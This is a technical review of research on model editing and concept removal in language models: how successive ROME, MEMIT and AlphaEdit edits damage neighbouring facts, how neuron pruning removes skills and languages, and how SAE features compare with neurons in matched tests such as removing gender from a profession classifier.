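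The largest overlaps are probably not superposition. In GPT-J's first layer, seven pairs of facts had an overlap of 1.00, and the next highest pair had 0.13. One of the seven consists of two statements about the University of Washington. Others pair "Pierre Trabaud" with "Patrick Rambaud", and "Windows 8.1" with "Mac OS X 10.1". Hu and colleagues describe such pairs as closely related knowledge. A simpler explanation is that the names end in the same token, and that by the first layer the model has done little to combine that token with the rest of the name. An edit there would change both facts, but only because the model has not yet distinguished them.

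A layer with thousands of neurons has room for 128 keys at right angles, so overlap among the keys for 128 facts does not show that the layer has run out of space. Two keys also overlap if they share a feature, such as "French person". The interference formula holds whatever the reason for the overlap, so it explains how edits do damage but does not show that superposition is responsible.

Hu and colleagues report that models become unusable after dozens or hundreds of successive edits with ROME or MEMIT, a later method that spreads many edits over several layers. When they repeatedly edited GPT-J with ROME, its confidence in unrelated facts fell gradually until it forgot them. They did not report whether it forgot the facts with the largest predicted interference first, which would have tested the formula directly.

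### Confining edits to unused directions

An editor can try to avoid overlap by writing only in directions that other knowledge does not use. *AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang et al., 2024) estimates the keys of existing knowledge from 100,000 Wikipedia facts and looks for the null space, the set of directions in activation space along which these keys have no component. It projects every edit onto this space, so that u is at right angles to all the sampled keys and their outputs stay the same. Another term in the objective protects facts written by earlier edits.

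The guarantee is exact only if the sampled keys have no component in the chosen directions. This is almost never true of real activations, so Fang and colleagues treated a direction as unused if its eigenvalue, which measures how large the sampled keys' components are along it, was below 0.01. They then made 2,000 CounterFact edits in successive batches of 100.

| Model | Method | Edit success | Neighbourhood score |
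|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Unedited | 7.9% | 89.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | ROME | 64.4% | 49.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | MEMIT | 65.7% | 51.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | AlphaEdit | 98.9% | 67.9% |
| GPT-J | Unedited | 16.2% | 83.1% |
| GPT-J | ROME | 57.5% | 52.1% |
| GPT-J | MEMIT | 98.6% | 63.6% |
| GPT-J | AlphaEdit | 99.8% | 75.5% |

These scores compare the probabilities of two answers, so a model that has lost all its knowledge still gets about 50%. A neighbourhood score of 49.4% therefore means the model has collapsed. Single edits had barely changed accuracy on the random facts in zsRE, but after 2,000 edits with ROME, Llama 3 answered 0.7% of them correctly, down from 31.9%.

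AlphaEdit did far better. Llama 3's scores on six language tasks held steady for 3,000 edits, but its score on neighbouring facts still fell by 22 points. AlphaEdit's projection protects knowledge only in the directions that the sampled keys use. An edit has to act on the part of the subject's key that lies outside those directions, and a neighbouring subject may well share that part.

Suresh and Hariharan's *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (2026) confirmed the results for 2,000 edits and then continued to 10,000. Each cell gives edit success followed by the neighbourhood score.

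| Model | 2,000 edits | 5,000 edits | 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 99.3% / 69.0% | 49.0% / 49.5% | 69.4% / 52.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 97.5% / 66.5% | 48.2% / 46.7% | 47.5% / 44.9% |
| GPT-2 XL | 99.5% / 66.1% | 49.2% / 51.3% | 48.5% / 51.8% |
| GPT-J | 99.8% / 75.7% | 48.3% / 51.4% | 97.8% / 62.2% |

All four models were at chance after 5,000 edits, and Suresh and Hariharan suggest that the null space may have filled up. But that makes GPT-J's recovery hard to explain, since 5,000 further edits should not repair the earlier ones. Suresh and Hariharan leave open whether the recovery is an artifact of the evaluation, which seems likely because GPT-J's scores on general language tasks declined only gradually over the same period. The damage to Llama 3 8B seems less likely to be an artifact. Its F1 score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from about 0.6 to nearly 0.1 by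 10,000 edits, and its ability to respond appropriately to safe and unsafe requests dropped sharply after about 5,000.

The results also vary between newer models. In Qwen2.5-3B, 2,000 edits succeeded 99.8% of the time and lowered the neighbourhood score only from 84.0% to 80.0%. In Gemma 2 2B, 45% succeeded, and the neighbourhood score fell from 86.1% to 55.2%. Suresh and Hariharan suspect that the cause is a normalisation step that rescales Gemma's MLP output before adding it to the residual stream, because AlphaEdit assumes that a change to W reaches the stream unaltered. They also found that edited models often wrote incoherent text even when the probability scores matched those in the original paper. They could not tell whether the editing or a bug in the published code caused this.

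### Overlap or growing weights?

Hu and colleagues call superposition the fundamental reason that repeated editing fails. But their formula multiplies each overlap by the size of the change, δ. Two studies reduced the damage by controlling the size of the changes, without trying to make the keys overlap less.

Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues (2025), in *Lifelong Sequential Knowledge Editing without Model Degradation*, tracked the norm of the edited matrices, a measure of their size, in Llama 3 8B. Over 10,000 edits, the norm grew more than tenfold with MEMIT and doubled with AlphaEdit. Larger matrices produce larger outputs, which take up a larger share of the residual stream. Before editing, the MLP in layer 8 supplied about 1% of the total norm of what the layers write to the stream. Afterwards it supplied 7% with AlphaEdit and almost 40% with MEMIT. The five layers edited with MEMIT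 together supplied 85%.

They also found that the optimiser raises the new answer's probability more than necessary. Unedited GPT-2 XL gives the correct answer to a CounterFact prompt an average probability of 39%, but after an AlphaEdit edit it gives the new answer 98%. Stopping the optimiser as soon as the new answer becomes the most likely one makes δ smaller. With MEMIT on Llama 3 8B, this early stopping raised edit success after 10,000 edits from 49.7% to 65.8%. A penalty on changes to the matrix alone raised it to 85.7%. ENCORE, which combines the two, raised it to 88.8% and preserved the model's performance on six general language tasks.

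A feedback loop may explain why the norm grows so quickly. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last*, show that in the simplest case, where C is the identity matrix, edit number n changes the squared norm of W by

(‖v_new‖² − ‖v_old‖²) / ‖k‖²

where v_old and v_new are the outputs for the edited key before and after the edit. They found that a larger W leads the optimiser to choose a larger v_new, which enlarges W further. The growth is then roughly exponential. If each edit adds 0.5% to the squared norm, for example, 400 edits multiply it by about 7 and 1,500 edits by about 1,800.

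To break the loop, they rescaled every new output vector to the length typical of edits to the original model, without changing its direction. They edited Llama 3 8B one fact at a time and recorded when its performance collapsed.

| Method | Edits before collapse | Edits before collapse with rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 400 | 1,500 |
| AlphaEdit | 4,000 | more than 21,000 |

In a separate test of 1,000 single edits, the rescaling left MEMIT's success rate unchanged and raised AlphaEdit's by one point, so it did not work by making the edits too weak to matter. The number of edits a model withstands depends on the procedure, so these figures are not directly comparable with those from studies that edit 100 facts at a time.

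Another 2026 study, *More Edits, More Stable*, examined a normalisation step used in some recent methods for long editing sequences. With this step, early edits made later ones more stable, and removing the step caused Llama 3 8B Instruct to collapse immediately. The step both kept the norms of the updates bounded and made successive updates nearly orthogonal, so either effect could explain the result.

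Overlap and growing weights therefore both contribute to the damage. If all keys were at right angles, earlier edits to a layer would not change its output for the next fact, so the feedback loop could not start there. Ordinary text would also be unaffected by a larger W, because its keys would not trigger the edits. Overlap lets the damage spread, and the size of the changes largely determines how soon the model fails. The comparison between MEMIT and AlphaEdit fits this view but does not separate the two causes, because AlphaEdit both avoids used directions and slows the growth of the weights.

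Edits still cause considerable damage even when the weights are kept under control. After 20,877 edits with rescaling, Llama 3 8B gave the new answer in 98% of cases and still wrote fluent text, but its neighbourhood score had fallen from 89.8% to 60.4%. ENCORE's score after 10,000 edits was almost the same, at 60.1%. So far, methods that preserve a model's general abilities have been much less effective at protecting the facts closest to the ones they edit.

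## Removing a concept or skill by suppressing many neurons

A skill such as programming depends on much more of a network than a single fact does, so removing it means suppressing many neurons at once. If each of them also carries other features, the unintended losses should add up. The total loss then depends heavily on which neurons the experimenter picks, because suppressing a neuron that is almost inactive outside the target skill does little other damage.

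### Pruning the neurons for a skill

Pochinkov and Schoots (2024), in *Dissecting Language Models*, tried to remove programming ability by deleting MLP neurons. They compared each neuron's activity on a "forget" dataset (code) with its activity on a "retain" dataset (general text from a collection called the Pile, with most of the code filtered out):

score = average |activation| on forget data / (average |activation| on retain data + ε)

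The small constant ε prevents division by zero. A neuron that averages 0.6 on code and 0.1 on other text scores about 6. At each step they deleted the 2% of neurons with the highest scores, then recalculated the scores, because other parts of a network can take over a deleted neuron's function.

In OPT-6.7B, a Meta model from 2022, suppressing neurons until accuracy on code fell by about 35% also reduced accuracy on general text by about 5%. When accuracy on code had fallen by 80%, accuracy on general text had fallen by about 20%. Relative to the loss on code, the loss on general text was more than twice as large in this second stage as in the first, as one would expect if the most specialised neurons are removed first. When perplexity on general text had doubled, perplexity on code had risen 64-fold. Some neurons clearly matter much more for code than for other text, but doubling the perplexity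 on general text is still serious damage.

The collateral damage also depended on which skill was removed. Pochinkov and Schoots found it harder to separate Python from other programming languages than code from general text, presumably because programs in different languages have a lot in common. In an image classifier with 100 classes, deleting the neurons for rockets cut accuracy on rockets from 93.9% to zero, but average accuracy on the other 99 classes fell only from 89.8% to 89.4%. That average drop of 0.4 points could in principle come from a single class losing about 40 points.

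The score makes hidden losses of this kind likely. Suppose a code neuron also responds, with an activation of 5, to a phrase that occurs once in 10,000 tokens of general text. The phrase adds only 0.0005 to the neuron's average activation on that text, so it has little effect on whether the neuron is deleted. The method therefore tends to delete neurons whose other uses are too rare to affect average accuracy much.

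Models trained with dropout were easier to prune selectively. The largest gap between the accuracy lost on code and on general text was 59.6 points in OPT-1.3B and 52.4 in Galactica-1.3B, both trained with dropout, and 46.2 in Pythia-1.4B, trained without it. Pochinkov and Schoots had expected dropout to make skills harder to separate by encouraging redundancy. They now suggest that it makes neurons more specialised, and cite an earlier finding that dropout suppresses superposition. Zhou and colleagues found that dropout made single units in an image classifier less critical. This is compatible with specialisation, because a skill can have several dedicated neurons that compensate for one another. The three language models also differ in their training data, so dropout may not explain the difference in selectivity.

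Sometimes the damage appeared suddenly as more neurons were deleted. To reduce toxic language in Llama 2 7B, Pochinkov and Schoots deleted 0.5% of the MLP neurons and 0.5% of the corresponding units in the attention heads. Toxic outputs fell from 1.5% to zero, and perplexity rose only from 7.90 to 7.94. After a second deletion of the same size, perplexity exceeded 100,000. Pruning attention alone did not cause this collapse, so they attribute it to a few critical MLP neurons, possibly ones with very large activations that disrupt the model's normalisation. These may resemble the rare critical units that Qin and colleagues found. Deleting one would harm everything the model does, whether or not features share neurons.

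### Silencing the neurons of a language

Languages make convenient targets because the same test can be run in each of them. Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*, measured how often each MLP neuron was active on Wikipedia text in seven languages. They divided the seven frequencies by their sum to get shares p₁ to p₇ and calculated the entropy:

entropy = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + … + p₇ log p₇)

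Entropy is low when one or two languages account for most of a neuron's activity. Tang and colleagues selected the 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy, excluding those rarely active in any language, then set each language's neurons to zero in turn.

Suppressing a language's neurons in Llama 2 raised perplexity mainly in that language. The main exceptions were related pairs, such as French and Spanish, or Chinese and Japanese, which shared about a quarter of their neurons. The damage spread much further when the model had to write answers. The table shows how far the scores GPT-4 gave Llama 2 70B's answers fell, on a scale from 1 to 10. Before suppression, the scores ranged from 2.86 for Japanese to 4.30 for Chinese.

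| Neurons silenced | Loss in that language | Average loss in the five others | Largest loss in another language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 1.84 | 0.48 | 0.63 (French) |
| French | 1.69 | 0.64 | 1.22 (Spanish) |
| Spanish | 1.50 | 0.82 | 1.62 (French) |
| Vietnamese | 0.96 | 0.62 | 1.02 (Spanish) |
| Indonesian | 1.32 | 0.62 | 1.09 (French) |
| Japanese | 1.02 | 0.61 | 1.09 (Chinese) |

In three of the six cases, another language lost more points than the target. Silencing random neurons barely changed the average score and changed no single score by more than 0.26, so most of these losses are too large to be noise.

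Perplexity may have missed them because that test supplies the correct text before each token, whereas errors can build up when the model continues from its own output. Some of the lower scores may also reflect answers in the wrong language. When its Chinese neurons were silenced, the model answered a Simplified Chinese question in a mixture of Traditional Chinese and English. *Language Arithmetics* (2025) reports that Llama 3.1 8B similarly switched to other languages as more of a language's neurons were silenced.

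Related languages share vocabulary and grammar, so damage to French from silencing Spanish neurons is weak evidence of superposition. Damage to Spanish from silencing Vietnamese neurons is more surprising, but both languages use the Latin alphabet, and some "language" neurons may respond to a writing system instead. In Llama 3 8B, *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026) found neurons selective for Hindi in its own script but not for Hindi in Latin letters. Ablating them multiplied perplexity on Hindi by 7.74, while ablating neurons that responded to both forms had modest effects. The replacement values came from a different kind of text, so spoofing may account for part of the increase.

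A neuron can be active often in one language without being important for it. Le and Li (2026), in *CRANE*, tested Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions and found that silencing the Vietnamese neurons chosen by Tang and colleagues' method slightly raised accuracy in Vietnamese, from 37.2% to 38.3%. Le and Li's own method selects neurons by tracing the model's output back to those that contributed to it. Silencing the Vietnamese neurons it selected lowered accuracy in Vietnamese to 22.3%, below the 25% expected from guessing, but also lowered accuracy from 45.8% to 35.2% in English and from 34.7% to 28.2% in Chinese. English lost about half of its margin above guessing, and Chinese lost about two-thirds.

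Le and Li describe the neurons they found as language-selective but non-exclusive. Their results don't support calling the Chinese set selective. Silencing it lowered scores by 1.6 points in Chinese, 2.1 in English and 3.8 in Vietnamese, while silencing the same number of random neurons lowered the Chinese score by 3.1 points.

Other studies found cleaner separation. *Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2025) silenced neurons for particular languages and cultures in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, with minimal effects on the others. However, it measured those effects by perplexity, on which Tang and colleagues also saw little damage to other languages. The effect of silencing neurons also depends on the model. *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* (2025) silenced the 1,000 neurons most responsible for moving text between a language's own representation and a shared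 one. Llama 3 8B produced gibberish, Mistral 7B became less fluent, and Aya Expanse 8B, a model built for many languages, stayed generally coherent.

With SAE features, there are fewer things to remove. Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, applied the entropy score to about two million features in Llama 3.2 1B and found 540 specific to one language. Suppressing a language's features raised perplexity on that language, with relatively little effect on others. Two other studies used direction ablation on two features at a time. *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) found much larger effects on the target language than on others. In Gemma 2 2B, removing several French features together hurt French more than their separate effects would suggest,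 without a similar effect on other languages.

*LangFIR* (2026) found the same selectivity in Llama 3.1 8B, except for English, where removing the features had almost no effect in most layers. Tang and colleagues had found only 836 English neurons in Llama 2 70B, compared with about 5,000 to 6,000 for each other language. A model trained mostly on English may process English with the same features it uses for everything else, so it may have no separate English features to remove.

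### Suppressing only part of a neuron's range

These methods silence a neuron on every input, even when it is active for a reason unrelated to the target. Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, proposed a narrower intervention called range masking. They found that a neuron's activations for one concept usually follow a bell curve, and that different concepts often have different means. Range masking sets the neuron to zero only when its activation is within 2.5 standard deviations of the mean, both calculated from its activations for the target concept.

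Suppose a unit averages 5 on sports news and 12 on business news, with a standard deviation of 1 for each. Range masking removes sports by deleting values between 2.5 and 7.5, which leaves the business values almost untouched. If the business average were 6, about 93% of the business values would fall in the same band, and range masking would do almost as much damage as silencing the unit completely.

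Haider and colleagues use "neurons" to mean hidden coordinates in the second-to-last layer. They selected the coordinates with the largest average activations for the target class (the top 50% in GPT-2 and the top 30% in Llama 3.2 3B), then tested how well the models classified texts. The table gives the accuracy lost, in percentage points.

| Model | Texts | Target class, full masking | Target class, range masking | Other classes, full masking | Other classes, range masking |
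|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | News | 87.1 | 84.9 | 15.5 | 6.3 |
| GPT-2 | Emotions | 73.5 | 73.7 | 10.3 | 4.4 |
| GPT-2 | Encyclopedia topics | 81.0 | 78.2 | 15.4 | 1.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | News | 93.4 | 93.5 | 66.0 | 48.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Emotions | 79.5 | 79.7 | 69.6 | 59.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Encyclopedia topics | 99.2 | 98.6 | 91.2 | 66.3 |

Both methods had nearly the same effect on the target, so their side effects can be compared fairly. Range masking did less damage to the other classes every time, but in Llama it still removed about half to two-thirds of their accuracy. Setting 30% of a layer's largest coordinates to zero would probably disrupt any classification, and without a comparison with random coordinates, we can't tell how much of the damage was general.

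Range masking worked better on narrower targets. When Haider and colleagues tried to stop Llama from predicting the word "they", full masking lowered its score by 50 points on "they" and 40 points on other pronouns, while range masking lowered it by 61 points on "they" and 9 points on other pronouns.

They also tried gentler changes than setting the activation to zero. The table shows how much each one raised Llama's perplexity on Wikipedia text from its starting value of 7.0 when the target was a class of encyclopedia topics.

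| Change to the selected coordinates | Applied to every value | Applied only within the target's band |
|---|---|---|
| Set to zero | 5.2 | 0.9 |
| Replace with the average | 7.4 to 8.8 | 0.4 to 0.7 |
| Halve | 2.9 to 3.7 | 0.5 to 0.8 |

Limiting the intervention to the band mattered more than the choice of replacement. The intervention caused large losses on other classes but only small increases in perplexity, probably because ordinary text seldom produces activations in the band. Other classes produce them more often, since the prompt is of the same kind and the model is about to produce the same kind of answer.

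In the same study, Haider and colleagues also tested direction ablation. They subtracted the average activation for the other news classes from the average for the target class, and removed the resulting direction from one middle layer of Llama. Accuracy on the other classes fell by 92 to 100 points, and perplexity rose by about 900 to 1,070. *LangFIR* used the same operation with little collateral damage, so the problem was probably the choice of direction rather than the operation. A difference between two averages can consist largely of a component the model needs for all text, and ablating the direction then removes that component too.

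### Hidden coordinates and SAE features

In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026) varied both how they suppressed units, with range masking as one method, and whether those units were neurons or SAE features. They used four SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, two with about 16,000 features and two with about 65,000, and one SAE for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The five tasks were labelling parts of speech, named entities, news, emotions and encyclopedia topics. They always intervened just before the model's output layer, and only at the token where the model gives its answer.

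They first looked for units shared between classes. For each of four parts of speech (nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs), they listed the 80 units with the highest average activation in Gemma. About 38% of the listed hidden coordinates appeared on all four lists, compared with about 18% of the listed features from a 16,000-feature SAE. The SAE features were less widely shared, but still far from exclusive to one class. A shared unit isn't necessarily polysemantic, because a unit that is always highly active, or that signals "a label comes next", would also appear on all four lists.

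Shared units can still respond with different strengths to different classes. Fereidouni and colleagues use this in a method called attenuation via posterior probabilities (APP). Let f₁(x) to fₖ(x) be the probability densities of activation x for each of k classes, and let t be the target class. If all classes are equally common, the probability that an activation of x came from the target is

π(x) = fₜ(x) / (f₁(x) + f₂(x) + … + fₖ(x))

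APP replaces x with (1 − π(x))x if x is within 2.5 standard deviations of the target's mean, and otherwise leaves it unchanged. When nouns are the target, a value that occurs only for nouns becomes zero. A value twice as likely for nouns as for each of the three other classes has π = 2/5, so it keeps 60% of its size. Even a value equally likely for all four classes shrinks by a quarter. But if every unit shrank by the same factor, the ranking of the model's answers would stay the same.

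Fereidouni and colleagues measured precision as the drop on the target class minus the average drop on the other classes. They calculated it for both accuracy and confidence (the probability of the correct label). Four SAEs, five tasks and two measures give 40 comparisons between SAE features and Gemma's hidden coordinates. The table counts how often the SAE features did better under each method.

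| Method | What determines the suppression | Accuracy (of 20) | Confidence (of 20) | Total (of 40) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full masking | Nothing; selected units go to zero | 15 | 4 | 19 |
| Range masking | Whether the value is typical of the target | 16 | 6 | 22 |
| Adaptive dampening | How close the value is to the target's mean | 17 | 12 | 29 |
| APP | How likely the value is for the target compared with other classes | 19 | 19 | 38 |
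| AURA | How well the unit as a whole distinguishes the target | 20 | 20 | 40 |

The counts suggest that SAE features help mainly when the suppression method takes the other classes into account. Fereidouni and colleagues conclude instead that partial suppression benefits from SAE features and full masking does not, but range masking is also partial and did little better than full masking. APP and AURA, which did best, are the only two methods that take the other classes into account, so they suppress a unit less if its activation is a poor indicator of the target. Full masking, range masking and adaptive dampening select units by their average activation, so they can pick features that the model uses for every class.

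The methods also differ mostly in their effect on confidence. Even under full masking, SAE features did better in 15 of the 20 comparisons on accuracy. With one of the 65,000-feature SAEs, fully masking a news class lowered accuracy by 67 points on that class and 7 on the others, but lowered confidence by about 43 points on both. In the other classes, the correct label usually still had the highest probability, even though that probability had fallen sharply. The results were worse for parts of speech, where fully masking SAE features lowered accuracy equally on the target and the other classes with all four SAEs.

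These precision scores favour strong interventions, because doubling the accuracy loss in every class also doubles the difference. The table shows the separate accuracy losses under APP, in percentage points, for Gemma's hidden coordinates and the sparser of the two 65,000-feature SAEs.

| Task | Coordinates: target | Coordinates: other classes | SAE features: target | SAE features: other classes |
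|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 27.6 | 5.1 | 58.1 | 27.8 |
| News | 35.6 | 0.8 | 62.4 | 2.2 |
| Emotions | 6.6 | 1.5 | 26.8 | 3.6 |
| Encyclopedia topics | 12.6 | 1.3 | 41.1 | 1.2 |
| Named entities | 9.2 | 1.2 | 54.1 | 3.3 |

On encyclopedia topics, the SAE features were clearly better, with more than three times the effect on the target and no additional damage. They also did less damage per point of target loss on emotions and named entities, but more on parts of speech and news. On parts of speech, applying adaptive dampening to the coordinates roughly matched the strength of SAE features with APP. It took 56.7 points from the target and 40.9 from the other classes, while the SAE features did about a third less damage to the other classes.

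The choice of unit and the method of suppression therefore depend on each other. If a unit's activations overlap heavily between classes, no rule based on that unit alone can remove one class and spare the rest. This probably explains why APP on hidden coordinates reduced performance on named entities by only 9 points. If the activations are well separated, setting the unit to zero on every input makes no use of that separation. Fereidouni and colleagues measured separation with a score that is 0 when a unit's activations have the same distribution for every class and 1 when the distributions do not overlap. For encyclopedia topics, the score was 0.41 for Gemma's coordinates and 0.68 for features from the sparser 65,000-feature SAE. Across both models, it correlated more strongly with the precision of partial suppression (0.77) than with that of full masking (0.66).

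Results on the DeepSeek model only partly confirm this account. SAE features did better than hidden coordinates in nine of ten comparisons under APP and in all ten under full masking, so the failure of full masking may be specific to Gemma or its SAEs. General damage was also much worse with the SAE, as APP raised perplexity by 1.3 to 7.1 on SAE features and by less than 0.3 on hidden coordinates. The SAE comes from a set trained on Llama 3.1 8B, so it may represent the distilled model poorly.

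Hidden coordinates are also a weak baseline. The axes of the residual stream are largely arbitrary, so SAE features could allow more precise suppression even without superposition. The advantage of SAE features in these experiments is good evidence that concepts do not align with hidden coordinates, but weak evidence about how many features share an MLP neuron.

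## Neurons and feature directions compared in matched tests

Most comparisons between neurons and feature directions change several things at once. ROME and knowledge-neuron editing, for example, write different vectors at different points in the prompt. A matched test uses the same model, task and score for both kinds of unit. The experimenter must also choose what else to hold equal, such as the number of units, the effect on the target or the size of the change to the activations, and this choice can determine which kind of unit scores better.

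### Removing gender from a classifier of professions

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) trained a linear classifier on the activations of Pythia-70M to distinguish professors from nurses using their biographies. Every professor in the training set was a man and every nurse was a woman, so the classifier largely learned gender instead of profession. The test set had equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. The predictions of a classifier that used only profession would match gender on half of these biographies.

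They then removed the classifier's reliance on gender with a method called SHIFT (Sparse Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming), which needs no labelled examples that separate gender from profession. They trained SAEs on each layer's attention output, MLP output and residual stream, estimated how much each SAE feature affected the classifier, and kept the 67 features with the largest effects. After reading the texts that activated these features most strongly, they judged 55 of them irrelevant to profession, such as some that promoted female words in women's biographies, and set those 55 to zero.

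Marks and colleagues could not do the same with neurons, because they found almost none that a person could interpret. On a scale from 0 to 100, crowdworkers gave the neurons most involved in this task an average interpretability rating of 36.0, compared with 81.5 for the SAE features. They therefore selected neurons without human judgement, using labelled examples from the balanced set to find the 55 that contributed most to gender accuracy, and replaced those neurons' activations with averages. For comparison, they also used the labels to choose 55 SAE features.

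| Classifier | Profession accuracy | Gender accuracy | Worst group | People who fit the stereotype | People who do not |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% | 99.3% | 24.5% |
| 55 SAE features removed, chosen by hand | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% | 92.5% | 84.5% |
| 55 SAE features removed, chosen with labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% | 92.8% | 84.2% |
| 55 neurons removed, chosen with labels | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% | 98.7% | 52.3% |
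| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% | 92.4% | 93.6% |

"Worst group" is the lowest profession accuracy among the four groups. The last two columns follow from the profession and gender accuracies. For a male professor or a female nurse, an answer is either right about both profession and gender or wrong about both. For the other two groups, it is right about exactly one. Since each kind of person makes up half of the test set, profession accuracy for people who fit the stereotype is the sum of the two published accuracies minus 50 points. For everyone else, it is profession accuracy minus gender accuracy plus 50 points. (The worst-group figure of 62.9% is too low to fit the other two figures in its row if the groups are equal in size, so it deserves less weight.)

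Ablating the SAE features clearly worked better than ablating the neurons, mainly because the classifier still relied on gender after the neuron ablation. It correctly classified only 52.3% of the people who did not fit the stereotype, while accuracy for those who did fell by 0.6 points. The remaining gender signal may hide some damage to the profession signal, but these figures give no direct evidence that the neuron ablation caused more collateral damage than the feature ablation.

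Removing the SAE features lowered accuracy by about 7 points for people who fit the stereotype. Most of this drop probably isn't damage either, because gender had made these people easier to classify. A classifier trained on balanced data gets only 92.4% of them right.

### The number of units

Marks and colleagues say the neuron test had an unfair advantage because it used labels that SHIFT does without. However, comparing equal numbers of neurons and SAE features favours the features, because removing an SAE feature removes its entire contribution, while removing a neuron removes only part of any feature spread over many neurons. If gender lay along a random direction in Pythia-70M's 512-dimensional residual stream, each coordinate would carry about 0.2% of the gender signal on average, and zeroing 55 of them would remove about 11%. Well-chosen coordinates should remove more, but they would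 have to carry far more than the average share to match the effect of removing a feature direction.

Another experiment in *Sparse Feature Circuits* suggests roughly how many neurons it takes to match one SAE feature. On subject-verb agreement, fewer than 100 SAE units accounted for most of Pythia-70M's performance, while about 1,500 neurons accounted for only half. At 15 neurons per feature, a fair comparison with 55 features would use more than 800 neurons. This ratio probably overstates the difference, because the SAE units included error terms, each of which contains everything that an SAE failed to reconstruct at one point in the model.

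Marks and colleagues use "neuron" for any coordinate of the attention output, the MLP output or the residual stream. Their experiment therefore shows that ablating 55 SAE features removes gender more effectively than ablating 55 of these coordinates, but it doesn't show how well ablating MLP neurons would work.

A better-matched test would ablate more neurons until gender accuracy fell to about 54%, then compare profession accuracy. In *Decoding Dark Matter*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) did vary the number of SAE features they removed, from 1 to 200, and chose the number that gave the best profession accuracy on separate data. They also fine-tuned the SAEs on 8 million tokens of text similar to the biographies, which raised worst-group accuracy by 12.5%. A test with a fixed set of SAE features may thus understate what feature directions can do, as a test with a fixed number of neurons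 may for neurons.

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, found that larger models needed more ablated features before differences between SAEs became clear, and they know of no principled way to choose the number. They also proposed a score that measures collateral damage directly, called targeted probe perturbation. It uses a dataset with several classes and a separate linear classifier, or probe, for each class. The experimenter ablates the SAE features that matter most to one probe, then compares that probe's loss of accuracy with the losses of the others. To find those features, Karvonen and colleagues gave each one the score

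(d · p) × (average activation on the class − average activation on other texts)

where d is the feature's direction and p is the probe's weight vector. The same formula would work for a neuron, with d as the neuron's axis, but they used it to compare SAEs with one another. In Gemma 2 2B, newer SAE designs isolated classes better than the standard design. The probes read the SAE's output directly, so the score doesn't include any damage to the model's later computation.

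### Feature ablation in larger models

Removing SAE features caused much more damage in larger models. In *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026) used SHIFT to remove 65 features from Gemma 2 2B and 71 from Gemma 2 9B. The last column of the table is again calculated from the published accuracies for profession and gender.

| Model | Classifier | Profession accuracy | Gender accuracy | Worst group | People who fit the stereotype |
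|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | Original | 69.6% | 79.5% | 4.1% | 99.1% |
| Gemma 2 2B | SHIFT | 72.8% | 51.6% | 43.7% | 74.4% |
| Gemma 2 2B | SHIFT, then retrained | 94.2% | 52.4% | 92.4% | 96.6% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Original | 70.8% | 78.2% | 23.4% | 99.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | SHIFT | 77.1% | 52.8% | 67.9% | 79.9% |
| Gemma 2 9B | SHIFT, then retrained | 96.0% | 51.3% | 90.3% | 97.3% |

Ablating the feature directions removed gender information almost completely, but accuracy for people who fit the stereotype fell by 25 points in the smaller model and 19 in the larger one. The loss of gender information cannot explain drops this large, because classifiers trained on balanced data label over 95% of these people correctly. The ablation therefore caused collateral damage.

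Retraining the linear classifier on the altered activations repaired nearly all of the damage. The activations still contained the information about profession, but the old classifier could no longer decode it correctly. In Gemma 2 2B, the low accuracy on the worst group suggests that the ablation biased the classifier towards one of the two professions, which retraining can easily correct. A language model's later layers are not retrained after the ablation, so the figures before retraining better indicate collateral damage inside a model.

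Yin and colleagues did not include a neuron baseline, so their results do not show whether intervening on neurons would have done more or less damage at the same gender accuracy.

### Circuits made of MLP neurons

Arora and colleagues, at the research organisation Transluce, challenged the idea that neurons are a much less compact basis than SAE features. They attributed much of the apparent gap to the way earlier comparisons ranked units and to their use of the MLP's output coordinates, which require far larger sets of units than neurons do.

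Marks and colleagues ranked units with integrated gradients, the technique that Dai and colleagues used to score knowledge neurons. Arora and colleagues replaced this with RelP, which calculates the slope of the model's output with respect to each neuron's activation. It does this in a simplified copy of the model, where attention weights, normalisation factors and the neurons' nonlinear functions act as fixed multipliers for the current input. It then multiplies each slope by the change in the neuron's activation between, say, a sentence with a singular subject and the same sentence with a plural one. RelP needs one backward pass through the model, whereas their version of integrated gradients needed ten. It also did best among attribution methods on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), a set of shared tests for this kind of research.

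They tested the chosen neurons on four types of sentence, such as "The secretaries near the cars", after which the model has to prefer "have" to "has". Their measure was

(m(kept) − m(none)) / (m(all) − m(none))

where m is the model's preference for the correct verb with only some units active and the others at their average values. If the chosen neurons account for the behaviour, the measure should be close to 1 when only they are active and close to 0 when only they are ablated. In Llama 3.1 8B, the set of about 200 neurons described earlier came close to both ideals. With integrated gradients, neurons had remained somewhat less compact than SAE features, so the ranking method accounted for the rest of the gap.

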